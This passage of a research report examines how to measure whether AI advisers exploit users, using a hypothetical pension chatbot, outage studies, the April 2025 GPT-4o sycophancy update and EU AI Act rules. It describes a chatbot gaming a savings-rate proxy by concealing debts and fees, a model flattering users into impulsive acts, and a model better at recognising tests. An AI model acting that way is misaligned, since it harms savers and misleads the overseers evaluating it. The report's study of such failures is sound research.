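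Average wealth can also rise when advice leaves some savers worse off. In the earlier trial, 40% of savers chose Fund B without advice and 58% with it. Suppose nobody moved from B to A, and everyone who had advice saved 9% instead of 8%. Average wealth would then rise by about £16,200, and a good index would correctly predict a gain, even though the 18% who moved to Fund B would each lose about £16,500.

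Athey and colleagues also show how wrong the index can be. If comparability holds, and advice can change the late outcome of people with the same early measures by at most c, the index is off by no more than c. Researchers can therefore be sure that a predicted gain of £25,700 is a real gain only if they can rule out hidden costs of that size, and a fund's fee alone can exceed that amount.

### How often early and late results disagree

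Technology companies constantly face this problem because they run thousands of short experiments but care about what users do over months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that effects seldom change direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision to launch a feature or not would have been the same at two weeks as at two months in 95% of cases.

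That seems to be a reason to worry less about the surrogate paradox, but in most of these experiments the late outcome was the early one measured again, such as how often people use a service. That link is much closer than the one between a savings rate and wealth at retirement. Two months is also short. And the experts said reversals are more common in some cases, including changes to content quality or pricing and aggressive attempts to make money from users. An adviser on commission is more like these cases than like an ordinary change to a website.

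For example, Facebook switched off several quality controls, including one that demoted clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

Sigerson and colleagues add two warnings that apply to advisers. Predictions from a surrogate index often come with narrow confidence intervals, but these don't account for the risk that its assumptions are wrong. The method also assumes that the early measures capture all of the treatment's effects, but a permanent change to a service keeps affecting people after the experiment ends. For example, a chatbot that helps a saver choose a fund this year may persuade her five years later to cash it in.

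### Three weeks, five days and twelve months

Most studies of AI advice end long before late outcomes can be measured. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report one of the more informative trials, run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them.

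Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% followed advice even when the stakes were high. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the overall share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Well-being did not similarly improve. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on the study's combined well-being scale. At follow-up the difference was 0.02 points, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so there was no clear effect.

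Following advice may be a poor proxy for benefiting from it. People who followed the advice reported better well-being at follow-up than those who didn't, by 0.11 points, but in the hobby group the gap was 0.17. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The trial can't show whether the proxy fails, though. If following advice added 0.11 points, a 16-percentage-point rise in the share of people following it would raise average well-being by only about 0.02, too little for this study to detect. People also reported their own behaviour, and three weeks is too soon to know whether leaving a job was wise.

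Some studies from 2026 follow people for longer. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Several changes, including in how close people felt to the AI, came mainly from repeated use rather than from personalisation. A trial with one conversation would miss such changes. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) randomly assigned students to use a well-being app called Flourish and found small improvements in loneliness and belonging, of about 0.03 to 0.04 on a standardised scale.

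The longest follow-up, about twelve months, is in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. People who stayed more involved with the chatbots tended to have lower well-being, and the researchers' models linked this mostly to spending less time with other people. But users chose their own level of involvement, and the follow-up survey measured all three at the same time, so loneliness could have driven people to the chatbots. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and the 63% who didn't may have fared differently. The UK trial kept about 95% of its participants but followed them for only three weeks.

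### When the adviser learns to raise the proxy

Exploitation is especially hard to measure with proxies, because a trick can raise the proxy without producing the benefit. In ordinary data, people save more for reasons such as a pay rise or a decision to spend less. But if a developer trains a chatbot to raise savings rates, training will favour whatever raises them most easily, even if that is a trick.

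Suppose that before the chatbot existed, nine in ten people who raised their savings rate by one point did so by spending less, and gained £25,000 by retirement. The tenth kept spending and ran up credit-card debt, which left her £15,000 worse off. The average gain was

0.9 × £25,000 − 0.1 × £15,000 = £21,000

Now suppose the chatbot finds that people agree to save more if it never mentions their debts. Many people think of savings and debts as separate pots of money, and the chatbot exploits this habit. If 70% of the new saving comes with credit-card debt, the average result becomes

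0.3 × £25,000 − 0.7 × £15,000 = −£3,000

The savings rate rises by one point in both cases, and an index based on the old data still predicts a gain of £21,000. More old data would make that prediction more precise but no more accurate, because the chatbot has changed why people save.

Athey and colleagues describe the same danger in advertising. If researchers learn from informative advertisements that clicks predict purchases, they will overrate clickbait, which gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Teaching to the test is the same problem in schools. The experts at the workshop called it "metric gaming". One gave the example of a company that finds that users active on day seven tend to be active on day sixty, then sends everyone a notification every seven days.

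*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to estimate the effect of an intervention at a company. The estimates after one month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But choosing whom to target by maximising revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. The early figures were useful for predicting the late outcome but less useful as a goal. The chatbot trained on shoppers' immediate ratings similarly earned good ratings but gave bad advice.

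A developer can cause the same problem without training on the proxy directly. If it tries a hundred versions of the adviser and keeps the one with the highest savings rate, it will tend to keep a version that raises the rate in ways that don't help savers.

### Checks on a proxy

Researchers can use several proxies that fail in different ways. A chatbot that hides fees can raise the savings rate, but it will also raise the average fee that people pay. One that ignores debts will leave people with larger credit-card balances. Suppose the old data in the pension example had included expensive funds, and had shown that each extra point of fees costs someone who saves £3,200 a year about £31,250 by retirement. With both measures in the index, the predicted effect of the advice is

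£25,700 − 1.2 × £31,250 = −£11,800

The true loss is £16,500. The simple formula underestimates it because it ignores the higher fee on the extra £400, but it correctly shows a loss. For a cost as predictable as a fee, researchers could also calculate the loss directly from the fund's terms, without the old data.

Adding proxies doesn't help if they all share a weakness. Satisfaction, trust and confidence in the choice may all rise if the chatbot flatters people. Proxies should come from different sources, such as bank records, a test of what savers understand and a specialist review. Sigerson and colleagues also found that experts preferred simple indices, because decision-makers lose trust in a number when nobody can explain why it changed.

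Developers should keep some proxies out of both training and the choice between versions. Suppose the savings rate climbs from 8% to 9% over three versions of the adviser, while the share of savers who can correctly state their fund's fee falls from 60% to 35%. The developer wasn't optimising the second measure, so the growing gap is a good reason to suspect that the savings rate no longer indicates what it used to. This check works only while the second measure stays out of development. If the developer adjusts the chatbot until savers pass the fee test, the chatbot may end up teaching them that one number while misleading them about everything else. An outside group could hold these measures and change them from time to time.

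Finally, researchers can follow a small random group to the end. If wealth at retirement has a standard deviation of £100,000, a trial with 1,000 people in each arm would estimate the effect of the advice to within about £9,000, enough to detect a loss of £16,500. Pension records would be a better source than surveys because they still include people who stop answering questionnaires. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop concluded that even a few long experiments are very valuable for checking a surrogate and cannot be replaced.

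The results will come too late for the first savers, and they may describe a chatbot that developers have since updated or that people have stopped using. But researchers can use them to learn which early measures were wrong, and by how much, before relying on the same measures to judge the next adviser. Until then, predicting a benefit from a new chatbot requires assuming that it affects people's lives through the same causal paths as whatever produced the old data.

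## Watching how a population's choices change after an AI adviser arrives

Few operators will withhold an AI adviser from a random group of savers for thirty years. Most launch it when it is ready, often in one region before another. Researchers can use these launches, as well as outages and government bans, in a quasi-experiment, a study that estimates a causal effect from an event nobody randomised. A quasi-experiment can cover a whole population making real decisions, but it needs stronger assumptions than a randomised trial.

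### From 3.6 points to 18

Suppose the pension adviser launches in half of a country's regions:

| Regions | Chose Fund B before | Chose Fund B after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser launched | 40% | 44.6% | +4.6 points |
| No adviser yet | 40% | 41% | +1 point |

Fund B also gained a point in regions without the adviser, perhaps because of a national advertising campaign. Subtracting that point leaves an estimated effect of 3.6 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the adviser, Fund B's share would have changed by the same amount in both sets of regions.

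If 20% of savers in the launch regions use the adviser and nobody elsewhere does, the effect per user is 3.6 / 0.20 = 18 points, as in the randomised trial. This step also assumes that the adviser doesn't affect non-users. If users recommend Fund B to their friends and raise its share among non-users by 1 point, non-users account for 0.8 of the 3.6 points, and the effect per user is 2.8 / 0.20 = 14 points. If instead 5% of savers in the other regions also use the adviser, the gap in use is 15 percentage points, and the effect per user is 3.6 / 0.15 = 24 points.

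*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives an example of this correction from a field experiment in which an app showed people reminder videos. The estimated effect on app use was 2.07% across everyone assigned to the videos, but 12.82% for people who were exposed to one. The ratio implies that only about one in six assigned users were exposed to a video.

Low adoption can hide a large effect. The next table keeps the effect at 18 points per user and changes only the share of savers who use the adviser. The last column gives the number of savers needed in each of the four groups (launch and other regions, before and after) for the 95% margin of error to be as small as the effect:

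| Savers who use the adviser | Effect on Fund B's share | Savers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 points | 460 |
| 20% | 3.6 points | 2,900 |
| 5% | 0.9 points | 46,000 |
| 1% | 0.18 points | 1.1 million |

Halving adoption roughly quadruples the sample needed. Pension records may be large enough, but a large sample doesn't correct a wrong assumption about trends. Suppose Fund B would have gained 2 points in the launch regions without the adviser, instead of the assumed 1. The estimate per user is then 5 points too high if 20% of savers use the adviser, and 100 points too high if 1% do. Researchers can check whether the two sets of regions moved together in earlier years. Even if the regions did, the operator may have launched first where it expected Fund B to grow.

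### Staggered launches, single launches and synthetic controls

When an adviser launches in one region after another, researchers can repeat the comparison at each launch, so a coincidence in one month matters less. They have to assume that the launch order is unrelated to how Fund B's share would have changed without the adviser, and that savers don't change their behaviour in anticipation of a launch.

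A region that already has the adviser makes a poor comparison for one just getting it if the effect is still growing. Suppose the adviser makes Fund B's share 3 points higher than it would otherwise be during the first six months, and 6 points higher during the next six. The north gets the adviser in January and the south in July. From the first half of the year to the second, the effect rises from 3 to 6 points in the north and from 0 to 3 in the south. Both regions rise by 3 points, so a study that used the north as the comparison for the south would find no effect. Researchers should compare each region only with regions that don't have the adviser yet.

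They also need that comparison because people's behaviour changes for other reasons. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a filter on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Every measure shifted during the trial, both for people who had the filter and for those who didn't. Researchers who compared only before and after could have credited the filter with all of these changes, but only views of offensive comments changed differently in the two groups.

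If the adviser launches everywhere on the same day, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which extends the old trend and looks for a break. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) does this for a policy on Weibo, a Chinese social network, with an equation that, without its adjustment for days of the week, is

Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since the policy + error

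The variable "after" is 0 before the policy and 1 from then on. β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in the slope. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time. A new tax rule in the month of the pension adviser's launch would violate the second assumption.

Ordinary fluctuations can also look like a break. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) used 47 weeks of data to test whether an attempt to attract more visitors from ChatGPT had worked. The regression estimated that referrals had jumped by 82%, with a p-value of 0.001. But when the researchers pretended that the change had happened on earlier dates, some of those dates produced jumps about as large, and the p-value from this placebo test was 0.16.

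The launch date can be unclear. On the petition site studied in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), the operator tested its AI feature for months before the full launch. The researchers used the start of testing as the event date because skipping the testing period would have left a six-month gap in the comparison.

A synthetic control is a weighted average of places without the adviser, chosen to match the launch region's history. Suppose Fund B's share is 40% in the launch region, 46% in region X and 36% in region Y. A mix of 40% X and 60% Y also gives 40%. If the shares in X and Y later rise to 47% and 37%, the mix predicts that the launch region's share would have been 41% without the adviser. Many mixes could match a single month, so researchers need one that follows the launch region closely over several years. They also have to assume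 that the match would have lasted without the adviser, and that the adviser doesn't affect X or Y.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used records from GitHub, a code-sharing site, to compare over 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban, about half of the usual 2.4%, and then recovered. Using a synthetic control, they also found that Italians' use of tools to bypass the ban increased.

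Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered over 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison group and counted more kinds of work. The ban now seemed to have helped less experienced Italian developers, who were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. Experienced developers' output of routine work fell slightly.

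Neither version could identify who had been using ChatGPT, and other AI coding tools remained available, so the effect on a typical user who lost all AI help could have been much larger. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italy with France and Portugal and estimates the effects of the ban and of its end separately. If losing access to ChatGPT caused the first change, at least some of that change should reverse once access returns.

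In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison, between Italian financial analysts and foreign analysts covering the same company. News about the company should have affected both groups. During the ban, the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreigners. Forecast accuracy also fell, which suggests ChatGPT had been helping the analysts inform investors.

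### What happens to trading when ChatGPT stops

Outages are shorter than bans but happen more often. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) studied trading in American shares when ChatGPT was down. ChatGPT had eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, averaging about two hours, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. Trading volume during them was roughly 10% below average. The decline began about 30 minutes into an outage, so people were probably using ChatGPT for research, not to place orders.

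*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines trading by small private investors during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares their trading volume in 2,340 companies' shares, in each five-minute interval, with the volume at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Volume fell by 5.6% during the outages. If 40% of that volume normally came from people using ChatGPT, and nobody else changed their trading, those people traded 14% less. The true figure could be quite different, because nobody outside OpenAI knows who was using ChatGPT at the time.

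In both studies, trades also moved prices less during outages and prices were less volatile, but the researchers explain this in opposite ways. Cheng and colleagues think that well-informed trading declined, and they found that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run. He thinks that ChatGPT normally leads investors to make the same mistakes together. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to fall further within minutes of heavy selling by private investors, but they recovered over several days. Good information should move a price permanently, so the recovery suggests that investors had overreacted.

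He's explanation is plausible but not well established. The pattern appeared in selling but not in buying, and most of the estimated differences between outages and normal periods were significant only at the 10% level. The two studies also cover different periods and mixes of investors, so ChatGPT could have helped some investors and misled others.

An outage works as a quasi-experiment only if its timing is unrelated to what people would have decided anyway. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 outages across 30 AI and computing providers. Among AI model disruptions with a stated cause, 19% came from too much demand and 27% from the cloud services the models run on. A market crash could send enough investors to ChatGPT to make it fail, and the crash would also change their trading. A cloud failure could take down a broker's website along with the chatbot. The results of He's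 study held when she excluded days with company news or major economic announcements, which makes it less likely that market events biased them.

Wu also shows how researchers can check their results against outcomes that an AI outage shouldn't affect. He studied people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger). On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of people releasing a new program fell by about a third (confidence interval 8% to 51%). Programs already running kept trading at the usual rate, and the number of people releasing contracts of any kind, mostly unrelated to trading, didn't fall. A general failure of the network would probably have reduced all three.

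Investors may also switch to another chatbot, which makes the estimated effect too small. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a newer study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

An outage can reveal only the effects that stop when access stops. Wu cites research on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for months and kept their faster pace when it was down. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a randomised healthcare experiment in which patients used a chatbot for about four weeks. The gap between physicians exposed to the experiment and other physicians closed completely once the experiment ended. The pension adviser could have temporary or lasting effects. For example, a saver who now believes that fees don't matter will still believe it during an outage.

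### People who choose automated advice

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied investors who adopted a robo-adviser, a program that builds portfolios automatically. Their 2018 working paper of the same title reports that people who had held fewer than five stocks spread their money more widely afterwards, with less volatility and better returns. Those who had held more than ten traded more, but their average performance didn't change.

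The tool also reduced, but did not eliminate, three biases: the disposition effect (selling shares that have risen while keeping those that have fallen), buying whatever has recently gone up, and the rank effect (tending to trade the best and worst performers in one's portfolio). Researchers could use the same records to check whether another adviser makes these biases worse.

The main difficulty is that people chose whether to use the tool. Adopters resembled other clients in demographics such as age, but they traded more actively and had more money invested. *Discussion on "The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising"* (An, 2018) says the study measured the tool's impact by comparing adopters before and after. But someone may sign up on the day she decides to sort out her finances, and she would then have bought more funds even without the tool. People who hold very few stocks at a given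 time also tend to hold more later, because some were only partway through building a portfolio.

The pension example avoids part of this problem by comparing whole regions, including people who never open the adviser. But the 18 points still apply only to people who chose to use the adviser. A cautious saver who avoids chatbots might respond differently if her employer made her use one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

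A faulty ChatGPT update in April 2025 looks well suited to this kind of study. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, encourage their anger and urge impulsive actions. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

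If flattery leads people to make rash decisions, resignations or impulsive purchases by ChatGPT users might have risen that weekend and fallen afterwards. No published study appears to have used the update to measure such decisions. Researchers have studied how people talked about other updates. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used an interrupted time series to track the mood and topics of an online forum about AI partners around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) measured Reddit users' opinions around several releases. These opinions may not reflect changes in decisions, since people can complain about a chatbot without deciding anything differently.

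A study of the April update would need dated records of decisions and some way to identify ChatGPT users. The effect on the whole population would be tiny. Suppose 10% of adults used ChatGPT that weekend, 1% of those users asked it whether to quit their job, and the update made them 5 percentage points more likely to quit. That adds one resignation for every 20,000 adults, and some of these people would have waited weeks before resigning.

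Users of other chatbots could serve as a comparison group, if their decisions normally follow the same trend. But OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, so even a clear effect could not be attributed to flattery alone. The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a sycophantic chatbot made people's behaviour less polarised on average.

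OpenAI is in a much better position to do this study. Before the launch, it ran an A/B test, in which it randomly assigned a small number of users to the new version and compared them with users of the old one. It looked at measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, and users seemed to like the update. A researcher could have asked consenting users in both groups a month later what they had decided.

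Later events have other drawbacks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. People could change their habits during the notice period, so comparing the weeks just before and after the retirement could miss part of the effect.

### Patterns that suggest exploitation

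Even if the adviser caused the rise in Fund B's share, population data can't show what it told each saver. But some patterns in the data are more likely if the adviser exploits savers than if it informs them.

The first question is whether people move towards options that pay the operator. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) found the opposite for a large American robo-adviser, whose customers moved into index funds, paid lower fees and earned better returns for the risk they took. The pension adviser's savers moved to Fund B, which pays commission, but there could be an innocent reason. The fund may offer a guarantee that cautious people want, or the operator may have sought a commission from a fund it already expected to recommend. If a third fund starts paying the commission instead, and savers move to it within weeks although no fund has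 changed its terms, the funds' merits are unlikely to explain the move.

Larger shifts among less informed users would also be suspicious. Suppose the adviser raises Fund B's share by 27 points among users who can't explain what a fund fee is and by 9 points among those who can, which still averages 18 if the groups are the same size. But people who know less also have more to learn. In the study by D'Acunto and colleagues, investors with the fewest stocks gained most from the tool. Researchers therefore need to check whether the less informed group ends up with cheaper and more suitable funds. *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2021) offers a useful design for studying outages. It compares failures at Robinhood, a broker popular with inexperienced investors, with failures at traditional brokers.

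A rise in dominated choices is stronger evidence of harm, because differences in taste can't easily explain it. But the rate can rise without anyone making a worse choice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 savers hold a dominated fund, and the adviser then persuades 200 people with no pension to open one. If 60 of them choose the dominated fund, the rate rises from 10% to about 13%, even though the original savers kept the same funds and the 60 may be better off than with no pension. Researchers should follow the same people over time and report new savers separately. They also need to rule out an honest mistake, such as advice based on an old fee table.

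The last pattern is a return to earlier choices when the adviser is unavailable. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors' trades began to match AI assessments of company news almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and stopped matching during outages. This suggests that they relied on the chatbot, but it doesn't establish that the advice exploited them, because people also do worse without a good adviser, as the Italian analysts did.

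Fund B's share can fall during an outage even if nobody chooses differently. Suppose 1,000 savers in the launch regions choose a fund each day. The 200 who use the adviser pick Fund B 59% of the time, and the other 800 pick it 41% of the time, so its overall share is 44.6%. If the 200 choose without help during an outage and also pick Fund B 41% of the time, its share falls to 41%. If they all wait until the adviser is back, the share also falls to 41%, because only the other 800 are choosing. Researchers can tell these cases apart by counting decisions, because in the second case the daily count drops from 1,000 to 800 and then surges when the adviser returns.

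Each of the four patterns has a different innocent explanation, so all four together would be hard to explain innocently. Researchers can make the test stricter by recording the adviser's recommendations before they look at what people chose. For example, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) found that several language models recommended undiversified portfolios and mainly picked companies that were getting a lot of media attention. If investors followed this advice, AI use should increase purchases of those companies' shares. A general rise in share trading would fit the advice less well.

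### When everyone already has an adviser

These designs become harder to use as AI advice spreads. Once savers in every region have several chatbots on their phones, researchers have no unexposed group to show what people would choose without one. People who don't use the chatbots can still be influenced by them indirectly. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) describes a woman who gives up social media but still hears its content from her friends, who have also picked up harmful habits of comparison from it. Similarly, a saver who never opens the pension adviser may choose Fund B because her colleagues did, or because her employer made it the default after it became popular.

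Researchers can still compare people or firms with more and less exposure to AI. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed those in less exposed firms by around 9%. This comparison assumes that both groups would have performed alike without the ban, which is doubtful if, for example, technology shares fell that month for another reason. Comparing two versions of an adviser is often more practical, but it can't show harm that both versions cause.

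Even the dates of new versions can be hard to find. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' answers daily and found that one from the French company Mistral became more cautious after a change that users would have seen mainly as a renamed option. A researcher who didn't know about such a change could mistake its effect for a shift in public opinion.

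The operator usually knows these dates and has the usage logs. Without the logs, researchers must estimate adoption from surveys, and any error in that estimate carries over to the estimated effect per user. If between 15% and 30% of savers in the launch regions use the pension adviser, the 3.6 points could mean an effect of 12 to 24 points per user. He lists the same gaps in her study of outages, in which she saw neither investors' questions to ChatGPT nor their individual accounts.

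Logs of the pension adviser's conversations wouldn't be enough to show whether it caused a change in savers' choices. CUHK Business School describes research that used records of investors' conversations with an AI platform. One of the researchers, Professor Wu, thinks the AI mostly repeats existing market sentiment, so its answers can match people's trades even if it influences nobody. To estimate the pension adviser's influence, researchers would need to link its logs to savers' later choices and know why some savers got the adviser, or a new version of it, before others did.

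## What regulators and developers accept as evidence

Outside researchers rarely get a company's logs, but regulators can demand documents, and developers can test a model before releasing it. Regulators and developers both have to decide how much evidence of exploitation is enough to act on. The European Union has put part of its answer into Article 5 of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, which bans two practices that overlap with exploitation of judgment.

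### The elements of Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation in general, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of particular vulnerabilities:

| Element | Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Use of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distorted decision | The system materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so they decide differently | The system materially distorts behaviour |
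| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, and under recital 29 of the Act the harm need not be intended. In February 2025 the European Commission issued non-binding guidance, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and its severity, context and cumulative effects all matter.

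The vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) don't include biases that nearly everyone has. If the pension chatbot shows every saver a very expensive third fund to make Fund B look cheap, a regulator would have to prove under Article 5(1)(a) that the technique was manipulative or deceptive. If the chatbot instead singles out confused elderly savers, Article 5(1)(b) may apply. Simont Braun's *Boundaries Of AI* (2026) gives a similar example of an AI system that targets older people with deceptive personalised offers.

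A regulator can investigate the technique and the distorted decision soon after the advice is given. Comparing variants that give the same information helps to investigate the technique, and a randomised trial estimates how many people decided differently because of the chatbot. When harm is delayed, significant harm and its causal link to the technique are the hardest to prove.

The words "reasonably likely" make this easier for some kinds of harm. Fund B's extra fee of 1.2 percentage points costs a saver with £100,000 about £1,200 in the first year, which may not seem significant. Over thirty years the fee reduces her pension by about 30%, and a regulator can calculate that from the fund's terms. The regulator can't do the same for someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to leave a job or put off an operation. That would require a proxy with a tested link to the later harm, and few advisers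 have one.

Experiments alone can't close this gap. For ethical reasons, Akbulut and colleagues measured only effects that fall short of the "significant harm" in Article 5.

### Enforcement so far

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules on enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most member states that took part in the Commission's consultation for that report saw no need to change the list of bans, and they noted how little practical experience there was. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Many countries were slow to prepare, and in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's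 list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

As of mid-October 2026, no authority appears to have announced a decision under either ban, so nobody yet knows how much evidence of manipulation would satisfy a court. The Commission's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), but that investigation concerns AI agents that hacked other firms. An earlier investigation into X over its Grok tool involved sexualised images and used a different law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

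If the pension adviser's operator built the chatbot on another company's general-purpose model, the AI Office would oversee the model and a national authority would oversee the chatbot.

### The Code of Practice and Google DeepMind's threshold

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to address large-scale risks, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harmful manipulation among them. Developers can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Signatories must assess the risks of harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On manipulation, the Code focuses mainly on models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful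 decision-makers. It sets no numerical limit, and each company defines its own risk levels and must justify which ones it accepts.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a manipulation threshold to its safety rules in September 2025. The threshold in the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. A model that reaches a lower alert threshold may reach the main one before its next assessment. The company calls its approach exploratory.

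Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller round of the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. That round involved 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked with a model told to persuade them and 189 read flashcards. Researchers also counted manipulative cues in these conversations and in others with simulated users.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when researchers asked it only to help the user decide. On most measures, both models influenced people more than the flashcards did, with no significant difference between the two models. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold or come near the alert level.

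The comparison between the two models could have missed a moderate difference, because even with 421 people per model, the margin of error for comparing two shares near 50% is about 7 percentage points. A more basic limitation is that the threshold concerns misuse that causes severe, large-scale harm. The pension adviser could cost thousands of savers a large part of their pensions, and perhaps breach Article 5, even if its model is far below the threshold.

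Google DeepMind again assessed harmful manipulation for its newer model, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to the report's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company can't rule out that the model is approaching three thresholds, for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the ability to evade oversight. Manipulation isn't among them, which suggests that the company considered the model clear of that threshold. But thezvi also reports that Argon is much better at recognising tests, so a low rate of manipulative cues in testing would be less reassuring than it was for earlier models.

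The framework recommends only moderate security for models that reach the manipulation threshold, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That is reasonable if people notice the harm in time, but savers who follow the pension adviser would have larger balances than unadvised savers for about 19 years before falling behind.

### Other developers

Other large developers differ in how they treat manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside weapons and cybersecurity. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and left it to other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. Anthropic's and Meta's equivalent policies in 2025 set no threshold for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all mentioned manipulation or related behaviour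 in documents about their models. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duty to address harmful manipulation against any of these developers whose models are advanced enough, whatever their own policies cover.

### How imperfect tests combine

No single test settles whether an adviser exploits people, but several together can make a strong case. Suppose a regulator believes, before any testing, that one in five chatbots like the pension adviser exploits savers. The odds are then 1 to 4. Researchers run two tests:

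- An experiment with information-matched variants, which an adviser fails if its wording moves savers to Fund B.
- A valuation test, which an adviser fails if savers who chose Fund B would no longer pay its price once someone has explained the fee and the commission.

A test's likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the adviser exploits savers, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. Suppose 60% of exploitative advisers and 20% of fair ones fail the wording test, which gives a ratio of 3. If 80% of exploitative advisers and 20% of fair ones fail the valuation test, its ratio is 4. When the pension adviser fails both, and the tests are independent, the new odds are

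(1/4) × 3 × 4 = 3

or 3 to 1. The probability of exploitation has risen from 20% to 75%.

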